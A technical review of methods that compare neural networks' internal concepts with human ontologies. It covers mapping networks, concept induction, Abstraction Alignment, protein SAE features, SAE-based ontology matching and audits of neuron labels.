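An early test used simple drawings of trains. For this, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, trained three image networks to recognise trains of type A, B or C respectively, and each was right about 99% of the time. They also wrote an ontology of trains. Its axioms for type B include:

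$$\mathrm{TypeB} \equiv \mathrm{PassengerTrain} \sqcup \mathrm{LongFreightTrain}, \qquad \mathrm{LongFreightTrain} \equiv \mathrm{LongTrain} \sqcap \mathrm{FreightTrain}$$

The ontology defines a type B train as either a passenger train or a long freight train. The image networks learned only from pictures labelled by type, without the ontology or labels such as "freight train".

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite then trained a *mapping network* for each class they wanted to find. This is a small classifier, sometimes just a single neuron, that takes activations from the last layers of an image network and predicts whether the train in the picture belongs to the class. In the main test, they trained each mapping network on 800 labelled pictures.

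A reasoner then combines the mapping networks' outputs. In one example, the type B network correctly classifies a picture, and the mapping networks detect a long train and a freight train but not a passenger train. The reasoner searches for a minimal set of axioms and observations that implies "type B". In this case, the train is both a long train and a freight train, which makes it a long freight train and therefore type B. A program needs the axioms to make this inference, because a plain list containing "long train" and "freight train" doesn't specify that the two together make a type B train.

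Among 1,000 pictures of each type, all the justifications for a picture were correct for 85.5% of type A pictures, 94.2% of type B and 90.6% of type C. A justification counted as correct if the mapping networks had correctly identified every class in it, even if the image network had reached its answer in some other way. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite accept this and offer the justifications as plausible reasons for the answer. Being able to read a class from a network's activations does not show that the network uses that class.

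The mapping networks seem to have found information that the image networks kept for their own task. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite call a class *relevant* to a type if, in some situation, learning that a train belongs to the class would be enough to conclude that it is of that type. Relevant classes were usually the easiest to recover. Whether a train has an open-roofed car is irrelevant to all three types, and the mapping networks failed to recover it from any of the image networks. Although "long train" is irrelevant to type C, they did recover it from the type C network, because most type C trains in the dataset happened to be long.

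Some classes needed far more activations than others. Four activations in the type A network were enough to identify "war train", one of the ontology's invented classes, with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than using all 10,480. For trains with a freight wagon, the best set the search found in the type B network had 2,374 activations, so looking for a single "freight wagon" neuron there would probably have failed.

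### Finding a class for each neuron

*Concept induction* works in the other direction. It starts with a neuron and searches an ontology for a class that describes what activates it. Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University has developed this approach over several years. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied it to a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. For each of the 64 neurons in one late layer, they did the following:

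1. Run 1,370 photographs through the network and record how strongly each one activates the neuron.
2. Take as positive examples the photographs that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum, and as negative examples those that activate it to at most 20%.
3. Link each photograph to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia, using the names of the objects that people have marked in it.
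4. Search for the class, or combination of classes, that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones.

The search program, ECII, ranks the candidates by *coverage*:

$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{\text{positive examples in } E + \text{negative examples outside } E}{\text{all examples}}$$

Suppose there are 20 positive and 80 negative examples. If "crosswalk" covers 18 of the positive examples and excludes 76 of the negative ones, its coverage is (18 + 76)/100, or 0.94. High coverage alone is weak evidence for a label, because a class that covers none of the examples would still score 0.80 by excluding all 80 negative ones.

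The hierarchy lets the search generalize. *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (2017), an early paper on using ontologies in this way, gives an example of two rules that differ only in that one is about oaks and the other about maples. If the ontology records that oaks and maples are trees, one rule about trees can replace both rules. However, many of the labels that Dalal and colleagues found just name an object or a pair of objects, such as "crosswalk" or "footboard and chain", so the broader classes may have contributed little to them.

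Linking photographs to the hierarchy also requires some ontology matching, which Dalal and colleagues did by looking for identical names. The same method wrongly paired the two conferences' classes called Paper. It could also classify a construction crane labeled "crane" as a bird.

To test a label, Dalal and colleagues used it to search Google Images. They counted the label as *confirmed* if at least 80% of the new pictures activated the neuron. For the neuron labelled "crosswalk", 165 of 186 pictures (88.7%) activated it, compared with 28.9% of the pictures found with other labels. They then used a second batch of pictures to test whether each neuron responded more strongly to pictures for its own label than to pictures for others. Of the 64 neurons, 20 had confirmed labels, and 19 of those passed the second test.

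Dalal and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the object names from the same kinds of examples and asked it for labels. GPT-4's labels passed both tests for 25 neurons, more than concept induction's did, but many were repeats. Only 12 were distinct, compared with 19 from concept induction. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) reports that 14 labels that ECII had ranked second were confirmed too, so the ranking of candidates is also uncertain.

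### How often a labelled neuron is wrong

A neuron can pass the 80% test and still be a poor detector, because the test doesn't measure its response to pictures without the labelled concept. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) measured this response in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*. A neuron labelled "building" was active on 89% of pictures of buildings, but also on 72% of pictures without one. Counting only activations above 60% of the neuron's maximum reduced the 72% to 2.3%, though it presumably excluded many pictures of buildings too.

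Combining neurons also reduced false positives. Three neurons associated with skyscrapers were individually active on 52% to 70% of pictures without a skyscraper. All three were active together on only 29% of those pictures, and on 95% of pictures with a skyscraper. This suggests that a class may correspond better to a group of neurons than to a single neuron.

Dalal and colleagues mistakenly interpret such figures as the chance that a detection is wrong. Their "buffet" neuron's activation exceeds 20% of its maximum on about 12% of pictures without a buffet. Suppose one picture in 100 shows a buffet and the neuron responds to every buffet. In 100 pictures, it would respond to one buffet and about 12 other scenes, so more than 90% of its detections would be wrong.

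### Recent results from concept induction

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) repeated the group's 64-neuron test on a different network and a different image collection, SUN2012. It confirmed labels for 32 neurons, of which 29 passed the statistical test. The method therefore seems to work on more than one network, but six of the confirmed neurons had the same label, "snowy mountain". Snowy mountains were one of the ten scenes the network had learned to recognise, so these labels reveal little about how it recognises them. Another confirmed label was "broccoli, cheese", which is odd for a network that classifies rooms, streets and mountains. The neuron may instead respond to something that pictures of broccoli and cheese have in common, such as a plate.

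*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, November 2026) used a very different ontology to study what networks that classify photographs of plants pick up from small image patches, most of which show only background. The ontology's classes are ranges of values for measurements of texture, edges and similar properties, with none for leaves or soil. A neuron's description might therefore be that one particular texture measurement lies between 0.105 and 0.150, which is exact but which few people would recognise as a concept.

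Dalal and colleagues started with 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements. They obtained descriptions that they could test on new images for 48,013 of these, and 13,164 passed, which is 27.4% of the tested combinations and 12.5% of the total. The pass rate was highest for measurements of edges, at 64.5%, and was only 4.5% for one family of brightness measurements. The average pass rate fell from 40% in the middle layers to 12% in the deepest ones. This decline may be partly due to the choice of ontology, since deeper layers may respond to things that are harder to describe in terms of texture.

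Zernike moments, a family of shape measurements, produced no usable descriptions. All 7,759 runs that returned an answer gave "Thing", the OWL class that contains everything and so can't separate the positive examples from the negative ones.

### Comparing a model's confusions with a hierarchy

*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at MIT and IBM, examines which concepts a model confuses, without looking at its activations. It assumes that a model tends to confuse concepts that it treats as similar. If the model has learned something like a human hierarchy, it should confuse boys with girls more often than with oak trees.

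The method takes the probability that the model gives to each possible answer and assigns it to the matching class in the hierarchy. It then adds these probabilities up to get a value for each broader class. Suppose a model can choose between five answers, and the hierarchy puts three of them under People and two under Tree. For two images, the results might be:

| Class | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
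| baby | 0.25 | 0 |
| boy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| girl | 0.25 | 0 |
| maple | 0 | 0.25 |
| oak | 0 | 0.25 |
| People (sum) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Tree (sum) | 0 | 0.50 |

Boggust and colleagues measure the model's uncertainty at each level by its entropy, $H = -\sum v \log v$, where $v$ is the value of a class. The entropy over the five answers is 1.5 bits for both images. At the level of People and Tree, it is 0 bits for Image 1 and 1 bit for Image 2. The drop in entropy between the levels, called the *abstraction match*, is 1.5 bits for Image 1 and 0.5 bits for Image 2. The hierarchy therefore accounts for all of the model's uncertainty about Image 1 but only a third of its uncertainty about Image 2.

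Adding probabilities can never increase entropy, so even a senseless grouping gets a score of zero or more. A useful comparison would be the score the same model gets with randomly chosen groups.

Boggust and colleagues first tried the method on an image classifier with 67.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny images. The dataset's makers sorted its 100 classes into 20 groups of five. On images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, the group People accounted for 74% of the model's uncertainty. This might mean the model has a concept of people, but a model without one might also confuse boys and girls because they look alike in small images.

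Most of the model's mistakes did not fit the hierarchy. In nearly half of all cases, the model was confident in a single class or group, but these cases included only 18% of its mistakes. In about half of its mistakes, the model spread its probability over at least four separate concepts.

Some of the mismatches arguably came from flaws in the hierarchy. The model confused sharks with whales and dolphins, which CIFAR-100 puts in a different group because sharks are fish, but this distinction is hard to see in an image 32 pixels wide. CIFAR-100 also divides vehicles into "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2" because every group must have exactly five classes. A model that ignored this division would score worse without making any mistake about vehicles.

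### Language models and medical records

Boggust and colleagues also tested five language models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, all now very old. The models had to fill in missing words in sentences about people's occupations, their birthplaces, and where things are. The human hierarchy came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from specific to general. It supplied over 1,500 concepts for occupations alone.

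In one case the correct answer was "composer", and the model divided its probability among other kinds of artist. An ordinary benchmark would mark this as wrong, but adding up those probabilities shows that the model had predicted "artist", which is correct. One expert who tried the method suggested having a model give the most specific answer above some confidence level. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, also see it as an advantage of ontologies that a system can use them to make an explanation more general or more specific for different readers.

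Using the hierarchy changed the results of an existing test, which checks whether a model prefers one specific answer, such as "Alberta", or one general answer, such as "Canada". BERT-large preferred the specific answer in 72% of sentences about occupations and 42% of those about locations. When Boggust and colleagues compared all the more specific words with all the more general ones, these figures rose to 82% and 97%.

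They also checked how often each model scored a correct occupation, at any level of the hierarchy, above every incorrect one. This happened in only 0.7% to 16.8% of cases, depending on the model. The figures are low partly because the comparison uses the highest-scoring word on each side, which favours the side with more words, and there are far more incorrect occupations than correct ones.

The experts found some strange confusions, such as between lawyers and painters. They also noticed that "professional" received some probability in all 4,994 sentences. One of them suspected that the models had picked this up from phrases such as "is a professional", where the word is often an adjective rather than the name of an occupation. If so, matching by name is again the problem, because the method assigns the word to WordNet's class of workers whichever sense the model learned.

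The third study examined the labels in a dataset rather than a model. The dataset, MIMIC-III, is a collection of hospital records that researchers use to train models. Medical coders had labelled each record with codes from ICD-9, a classification of diseases and procedures with 21,116 entries in the version the study used. Boggust and colleagues added up the codes through the ICD-9 hierarchy for 3,372 records and showed the results to four specialists in medical coding.

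The specialists were concerned that codes for "other" and "unspecified" conditions often appeared together. A model trained on these records might learn to use vague codes where a precise one was available. The coders who labelled the records may have been careless, but ICD-9 was also at fault, and the World Health Organization made the codes more specific in the next edition. As with the sharks, the mismatch didn't show which side needed correcting.

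Abstraction Alignment examines only a model's outputs, as a proxy for its internal concepts. A concept that affects the model's answers but isn't itself a possible answer can't appear in the results. Boggust and colleagues add that the method reveals little when a model is confidently right, because there is no uncertainty to explain.

### Protein features and curated annotations

Biology offers a good test for SAE features because experts have spent decades classifying the parts of proteins. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a small version of ESM-2, which learns from amino acid sequences much as a language model learns from text. They compared the features with 433 concepts, such as binding sites and domains (distinct sections of a protein), from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database.

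Simon and Zou matched features to concepts by their shared instances. For each pair, they tried five activation thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure. They counted a pair as a match if its F-measure was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. The comparison mainly uses the database's lists of each concept's members, and it doesn't use axioms or a hierarchy.

Simon and Zou had to change how they computed recall. One feature is active on only two amino acids in a type of domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. It is never active outside these domains, so its precision is perfect, but its recall is only 0.011 if each amino acid is counted separately. They instead counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised the recall to 1.0. This is reasonable for finding domains, but calling the feature equivalent to the domain would overstate the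 match, because the feature marks only a small part of it.

In the best layer, 2,548 of the 10,240 features matched a concept, and the matches in a single layer covered up to 143 of the 433 concepts. Far fewer of the model's individual neurons matched a concept, at most 46 in any layer. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs, none of the features matched a biological concept, though hundreds still responded to particular amino acids. The matches therefore depend on what the model learned in training.

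Across the layers, however, fewer than 20% of the features matched any Swiss-Prot concept. Some of the rest may have no clear meaning, but others seem to represent something that Swiss-Prot's concepts leave out. For example, one responds to a kind of spiral structure that Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate. Simon and Zou had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write descriptions of 1,200 features, and these descriptions predicted the features' activity on new proteins fairly well (the median correlation was 0.72). The accuracy of a description's predictions was almost unrelated to how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot.

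Swiss-Prot also has gaps in its lists of members. One feature responds to a short pattern called a Nudix box, and it was strongly active on a protein that Swiss-Prot didn't list as having one, though another database did. The score would have counted this correct activation as an error.

Model size also matters. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared the small ESM-2 with a much larger version, using 476 concepts. Features from the large model captured 233 of these (49%), while those from the small one captured at most 95 (20%).

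A longer list of concepts doesn't guarantee more matches. *RumiFold* (2026) compared the features of a newer protein model with 9,276 concepts, including terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do. Only 13.7% of the features that were ever active received a label. This figure is a lower bound because some annotations are missing, and it isn't directly comparable with Simon and Zou's because the study used a different rule for assigning labels.

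### When the ontology has no suitable class

All these methods can find only concepts that the human side already contains. They differ in what happens when a suitable class is missing:

| Method | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Mapping networks | nobody trains a classifier for the concept, so it never appears |
| Concept induction | the neuron gets the best label available, or "Thing" |
| Abstraction Alignment | the model's confusion looks like a mistake |
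| Matching to Swiss-Prot | the feature stays unlabelled |

The protein studies handle this best because they count the features that match nothing. A language model asked to describe every feature may write descriptions even for those. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses 16,384 protein features, each with a detailed description written by GPT-5. Those features probably don't all have a clear biological meaning.

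A larger ontology is missing fewer classes but makes accidental matches more likely. With 2 million classes, a search can usually find one that happens to separate a particular set of photographs. ECII proposed a label for each of the 64 neurons in the 2024 study, and new pictures confirmed only 20 of the labels.

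## Can a model's features be used to match two human ontologies?

Two more studies use a model's features to compare one human ontology with another, whereas the studies discussed so far compare a model with human classes. They give a language model a text about each class, record which SAE features become active, and treat two classes as similar if their texts activate similar features. The matching can work even if nobody has named the features.

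Both studies use SAEs from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), an open collection for Google's Gemma 2 models.

### Features that survive translation

The features that a description activates depend on its wording as well as its meaning. O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to use translation to filter out the effect of wording. They reasoned that a feature active on both the English and French descriptions of a class is more likely to reflect the class's meaning.

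They took the conference ontologies from OAEI and turned each class's axioms into a short and a long English description. An automatic service translated these into French and Chinese, sometimes badly. One French description of Author contains "certaines écritures" ("certain writings"), apparently from "some writes", which in the ontology means that an author writes at least one thing. O'Reilly and colleagues ran the texts through Gemma 2 2B, kept only the features that were active in both English and the translation, and averaged their strengths. They then computed the cosine similarity for pairs of classes and measured how well it correlated with the reference alignment:

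| Description | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Long | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The rise from 0.09 to 0.39 is large, but 0.39 is still a loose relationship. It also makes the similarity look more useful for matching than it is, because O'Reilly and colleagues compared equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, whereas only 174 of the roughly 95,000 possible pairs match. A matcher that relied on this similarity would probably propose far more wrong pairs than right ones.

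The study also doesn't compare its method with matching by name. Its worked example pairs two classes that are both called Author, which any string matcher would find. The study doesn't show that translation in particular helped, either. Averaging two differently worded English descriptions would also remove features that depend on wording, and might have worked as well.

Features that are active in two languages don't necessarily have the same effect in both. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*. Using maths problems in six languages, they swapped the strengths of shared features between languages and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. They also trained SAEs to respond more similarly across languages. In Gemma 3 4B, this training made the features' activity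 more alike at all 16 layers tested, but swapping the features' strengths then disrupted the predictions more at every layer.

### What was left of "Author"

O'Reilly and colleagues list the features for one ontology's Author class, using the long description. The English text activated 11 different features and the Chinese text eight, with three in common. The labels of those three are about:

- the token "Sant", in connection with "orum" and "ana"
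- numerical outputs and their metadata
- the token "N", in connection with digits that appear later

None of these has an obvious link to authorship. O'Reilly and colleagues accept that the labels don't fit an intuitive idea of the class, but suggest that the surviving features represent its meaning more purely.

The labels may be wrong, the features may respond to something about the format of the descriptions, or the labels may belong to other features. The one link that O'Reilly and colleagues give for a label leads to a dictionary for the attention component of layer 0, but they ran the texts through SAEs at all 26 layers and don't specify which layer the example comes from. Feature 6035 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 6035 in another, so a label from the wrong dictionary would be meaningless. None of these problems would change the correlations in the table, because O'Reilly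 and colleagues computed them without the labels.

### Giving rare features more weight

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) develops a more successful method, SAE-IDF. For each class $s$, it gives the model several texts that contain context from the class's ontology, such as a list of instances or the axioms that mention the class. Each text ends with the class's name, so the model has already processed the context when it reaches the name. The method then averages the strengths of the features active on the name, over the name's tokens and over the texts, to get a code $a(s)$ for the class.

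Some features are active on nearly every class and make them all look alike. Search engines have the same problem with words such as "the", and many solve it with *inverse document frequency* (idf), which gives common words less weight. SAE-IDF does this with features. If $N$ is the number of classes in the collection and $\mathrm{df}(f)$ is the number on which feature $f$ is active, then

$$\mathrm{idf}_f = \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{N}{1+\mathrm{df}(f)}\right), \qquad w_f(s) = a_f(s)\,\mathrm{idf}_f.$$

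The similarity of classes $s$ and $t$ is the cosine of their weighted codes:

$$\cos(w(s),w(t)) = \sum_f \frac{w_f(s)\,w_f(t)}{\lVert w(s)\rVert\,\lVert w(t)\rVert}$$

Each term in the sum comes from one feature, so a person can see how much each feature contributed to a match.

Take the two conferences again, and suppose that the collection has 100 classes and the dictionary has just three features. The first conference's Paper should match the second's Submission. With invented strengths, the calculation looks like this:

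| Feature | Active on | idf | Paper (first) | Submission (second) | Paper (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| notation | 99 classes | 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| scholarly writing | 19 classes | 1.61 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| things sent in for a decision | 4 classes | 3.00 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cosine with Paper (first), unweighted | | | | 0.975 | 0.991 |
| Cosine with Paper (first), weighted | | | | 0.848 | 0.732 |

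Without the weights, the notation feature dominates, and the two classes called Paper look most alike. With the weights, that feature contributes nothing and Submission ranks first. The rarest feature contributes 0.658 of the 0.848 match score, or 78%.

As with text embeddings, the cosine ranks the candidates without showing which relation holds.

### Results on 12 tasks

Yang and colleagues tested SAE-IDF on six kinds of material: ontologies in different languages, biomedical ontologies, knowledge graphs (large databases of facts), columns of tables, computer programs, and mathematical statements written for different proof checkers. In each task, the method ranks candidate matches for every item. The score is the *mean reciprocal rank*, which is 1 if the correct candidate always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

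The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B with a dictionary of 131,072 features. "Text" is the best of several methods that compare words or letters. "Raw activations" compares the model's activations without an SAE. *IRIS* (2026) also matches knowledge graphs by comparing a language model's vectors without named features. "Random" replaces the SAE with a random dictionary but keeps the idf weights.

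| Task | Text | Raw activations | Random | SAE without idf | SAE-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Isabelle (proof checkers) | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.961 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.741 | 0.539 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Programs in seven languages* | 0.468 | 0.454 | 0.417 | 0.449 | 0.464 |
| Table columns | not reported | 0.766 | 0.647 | 0.685 | 0.856 |
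| NELL to DBpedia (knowledge graphs) | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.938 | 0.976 |
| YAGO to Wikidata (knowledge graphs) | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.797 | 0.872 | 0.962 |
| Conferences, Chinese to English | 0.230 | 0.650 | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
| Conferences, Russian to English | 0.234 | 0.644 | 0.542 | 0.252 | 0.765 |
| Conferences, Arabic to English | 0.238 | 0.595 | 0.425 | 0.225 | 0.722 |
| Cancer thesaurus to disease ontology | 0.779 | 0.701 | 0.692 | 0.696 | 0.817 |
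| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.734 | 0.812 | 0.788 | 0.801 | 0.886 |

*This benchmark has its own version of the score.

SAE-IDF beats the raw activations on all 12 tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B, it beats them on all but the programs. The gain is largest where the two sides look least alike, as with Lean 4 and Metamath, and smallest for programs, where people often keep the same variable names when translating.

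For ontologies, however, much of the gain doesn't require an SAE. Yang and colleagues also corrected the raw activations by subtracting their average and removing the direction along which they vary most. This scored 0.760, 0.751 and 0.702 on the three conference tasks, which was not reliably different from SAE-IDF. With Llama, it scored significantly higher than SAE-IDF on anatomy (0.871 against 0.844). Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model trained for search, also scored higher than SAE-IDF on many tasks, including anatomy and two of the three conference tasks.

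Yang and colleagues didn't compare SAE-IDF with LogMap or other dedicated matchers. Its scores also can't be compared with the F-measures that OAEI reports for MultiFarm, the source of the conference tasks, because SAE-IDF only had to rank candidates for items known to have a match.

The method also depends on how well the model can interpret a notation. On three standard notations for chemical structures, neither SAE-IDF nor the raw activations scored above 0.03, which is close to chance.

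### Why the random dictionary matters

Partly random SAEs score about as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed some of an SAE's weights at or near random values and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to a model, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Good results with an SAE may therefore be weak evidence about what it learned in training.

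SAE-IDF passes a test of this kind. Yang and colleagues gave the random dictionary the same number of features as the SAE, nearly the same average number of active features per token, and the same weighting formula. The random dictionary did worse than the raw activations on every task, and significantly worse than SAE-IDF on 16 of 17 statistical comparisons. So having many sparse features with idf weights isn't enough, and the trained features must carry information about what the two sides have in common.

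The two studies used different random designs, though. Yang and colleagues made the whole encoder random. One of Korznikov and colleagues' designs fixed only the decoder's directions and trained the encoder, which would be harder to beat. The random code was also more uneven than the SAE's, with 11% of its features never active in the sample used to set its threshold.

The learned features aren't enough by themselves either. Without idf, the SAE did worse than the raw activations on most tasks, including all three conference tasks. The idf weights also have to reflect how rare each feature is in the collection being matched. When Yang and colleagues based the weights on how often each feature is active in general text, the score for Lean 4 and Metamath fell from 0.661 to 0.190.

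### Merging systems and declining to answer

Yang and colleagues also tried to merge four proof checkers' versions of 489 mathematical problems. They linked two statements if each was the other's top match, then grouped everything that the links connected. Perfect links would give 489 groups:

| Method | Precision of links | Share of statements linked | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.900 | 0.340 | 1,096 |
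| SAE without idf | 0.616 | 0.299 | 1,143 |
| SAE-IDF | 0.983 | 0.639 | 758 |

SAE-IDF comes closest but still leaves many versions of the same problem in separate groups. Even at a precision of 0.983, the few wrong links matter because they chain like false owl:sameAs links.

A matcher can avoid some wrong links by abstaining when confidence is low. Yang and colleagues measured confidence by the gap between the best and second-best candidates, then calculated the share of queries each method could answer with at least 90% precision. From Lean 4 to HOL Light, SAE-IDF could answer 93% of queries, compared with 24% for the raw activations. From Lean 4 to Metamath, the figures were 24% and 1%. For Chinese conference terms, they were nearly equal, at 41% and 42%.

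Every query in these tests had a correct answer among the candidates. When a class has no counterpart, such as the second conference's desk rejections, the method has to reject every candidate. Yang and colleagues note that they didn't test whether SAE-IDF can recognise such cases.

### What the labels add to a match

SAE-IDF can list the features behind each match, with automatically generated labels from the public site Neuronpedia. Some of these lists are convincing. For example, the Chinese word for "fee" in one conference ontology should match "fee for conference" in another. This match ranked 13th with raw activations and 40th with the unweighted SAE, but first with SAE-IDF, where 88% of the similarity came from a feature labelled "fees and payment structures".

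In the proof checkers, programs and tables, a match is harder to summarise because 10 to 21 features typically accounted for half of the similarity. In one match between Lean 4 and HOL Light, the top feature, "floor and rounding operations", contributed only 9%.

Other labels are unreliable. When Yang and colleagues recalculated 2,315 correct matches without idf weights, a feature labelled "mathematical or programming notation" was among the top five contributors in 99% of them. With idf weights, it was never in the top five. The feature is active on 99% of the tokens in a large collection of general text, so notation can't be what activates it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many tracked properties such as a token's position, its part of speech or how uncertain the model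 was about the next token. The "notation" feature may do something similar.

The lists can also help explain mistakes. A table column called "src_id" contained only the value 1, and its main link to the correct column was a feature labelled "positive integers", which a wrong column also had. In another case, SAE-IDF matched the Chinese term for "has first name" with "has name" instead of "has first name". The top feature for both candidates was labelled "variable names in programming code", which gives little idea of what the shared feature represents.

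A sensible-looking list of features doesn't show that a match is right. Yang and colleagues drew a random sample of failures and compared the features supporting the wrong candidate with those supporting the correct one. In each group, about 62% of the features had labels that described a concept. Someone who approved matches because they seemed to rest on real concepts would therefore have little basis for telling the correct candidate from the wrong one.

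Yang and colleagues warn that the labels can mislead, and that "they describe matches but never compute them". Shuffling all the labels at random would leave every score in the tables above unchanged. The scores are therefore good evidence that the features carry information about shared meaning, but they can't show that "fees and payment structures" is the right name for one of the model's concepts.

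They don't single out one list of concepts either. On the two harder proof-checker tasks, SAE-IDF beat the raw activations in all 39 configurations that Yang and colleagues tried, including dictionaries with about 16,000 to a million features. Dictionaries of such different sizes can divide up the same activations in very different ways.

Labels do affect the results if a method uses them to choose features. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) searched collections of text for properties such as "model stuck in repetitive loop". They found features whose labels were similar to the property, then ranked the texts by how strongly they activated those features. Writing new labels using two of the text collections improved the search on similar material. A bad label can make the search fail, so a successful search is some evidence for the labels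 as well as the features.

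## How can a feature's name be tested, and can rival mappings pass the same test?

A successful search with a feature's label is some evidence that the label is right, but there are more direct tests. Someone who labels a feature "academic papers" is in effect proposing an equivalence, like those in an alignment between two ontologies. An equivalence combines two claims:

$$\text{texts that activate the feature} \sqsubseteq \text{texts about academic papers}$$

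$$\text{texts about academic papers} \sqsubseteq \text{texts that activate the feature}$$

Real features have exceptions, so researchers measure how often each claim holds. They use precision for the first claim and recall, which they often call *sensitivity*, for the second. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts are about academic papers, and that the feature is active on 60 texts, 54 of which are among those 100. Its precision is 54/60 = 0.90 and its recall is 54/100 = 0.54, so a search that relied on this feature would miss 46 of the 100 texts about papers.

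In an intervention test, researchers change a feature's strength and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts. Strengthening a feature labelled "academic papers", for example, should make the model more likely to mention papers. A feature could have perfect precision and recall and still fail this test, because a model's activations can contain information that the model never uses.

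### What top examples leave out

A judge model that labels a feature from its strongest examples can identify what they have in common, which helps with precision, at least for strong activations. But if the label is "academic papers", the examples can't include passages about academic papers where the feature stayed inactive, so they provide no evidence about recall.

The scores that researchers give to labels can have the same gap. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined a score that OpenAI researchers had used for neuron labels written by GPT-4. It compared predicted and actual activations on ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score can reveal the mistake only if one of the five random texts contains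 "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance of this is

$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005.$$

The label can get a perfect score 99.5% of the time, even though the neuron is inactive on half of what the label covers.

### An early audit of neuron labels

Huang and colleagues then tested labels that OpenAI's researchers had published for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. They sampled 300 labels from the top-scoring 0.6%. To measure recall, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. To measure precision, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fitted the label.

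The neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fitted their labels (a recall of 0.64), and 50% of the strings that activated them fitted the labels (a precision of 0.50). Huang and colleagues swap these two terms because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

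The intervention tests went worse. Huang and colleagues give the example prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, replacing its value with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. Changing a single neuron did not have the predicted effect on any of their tasks, which included converting units, changing the tense of verbs and naming capital cities. When they changed groups of neurons, choosing them by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random on most tasks. Choosing the neurons whose activity best tracked the relevant words worked far better, so the layer did contain usable information about the concepts, but the labels were a poor guide to where it was.

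Some of the labels were also too vague to test properly. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves open whether question marks count. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to", which doesn't specify whether the neuron's concept is equivalent to the named one, narrower, or merely overlapping.

These figures describe individual neurons in an old model, with early labels, and shouldn't be read as an estimate for current SAE features.

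### How often SAE features miss similar texts

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested recall without using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activate it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

Leaving the label out of the instructions helps distinguish a badly described feature from one that is inactive on texts just like its own examples. In early trials, Tian and colleagues included automatically written labels, and the new passages activated the feature less often, apparently because some labels were too general. A typical label's recall is therefore probably lower than its feature's sensitivity.

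Tian and colleagues ran their main test on a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Most of the features they could test did well. But of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 of those on no more than a fifth. A reader could not have spotted this problem from the features' clear examples and high scores.

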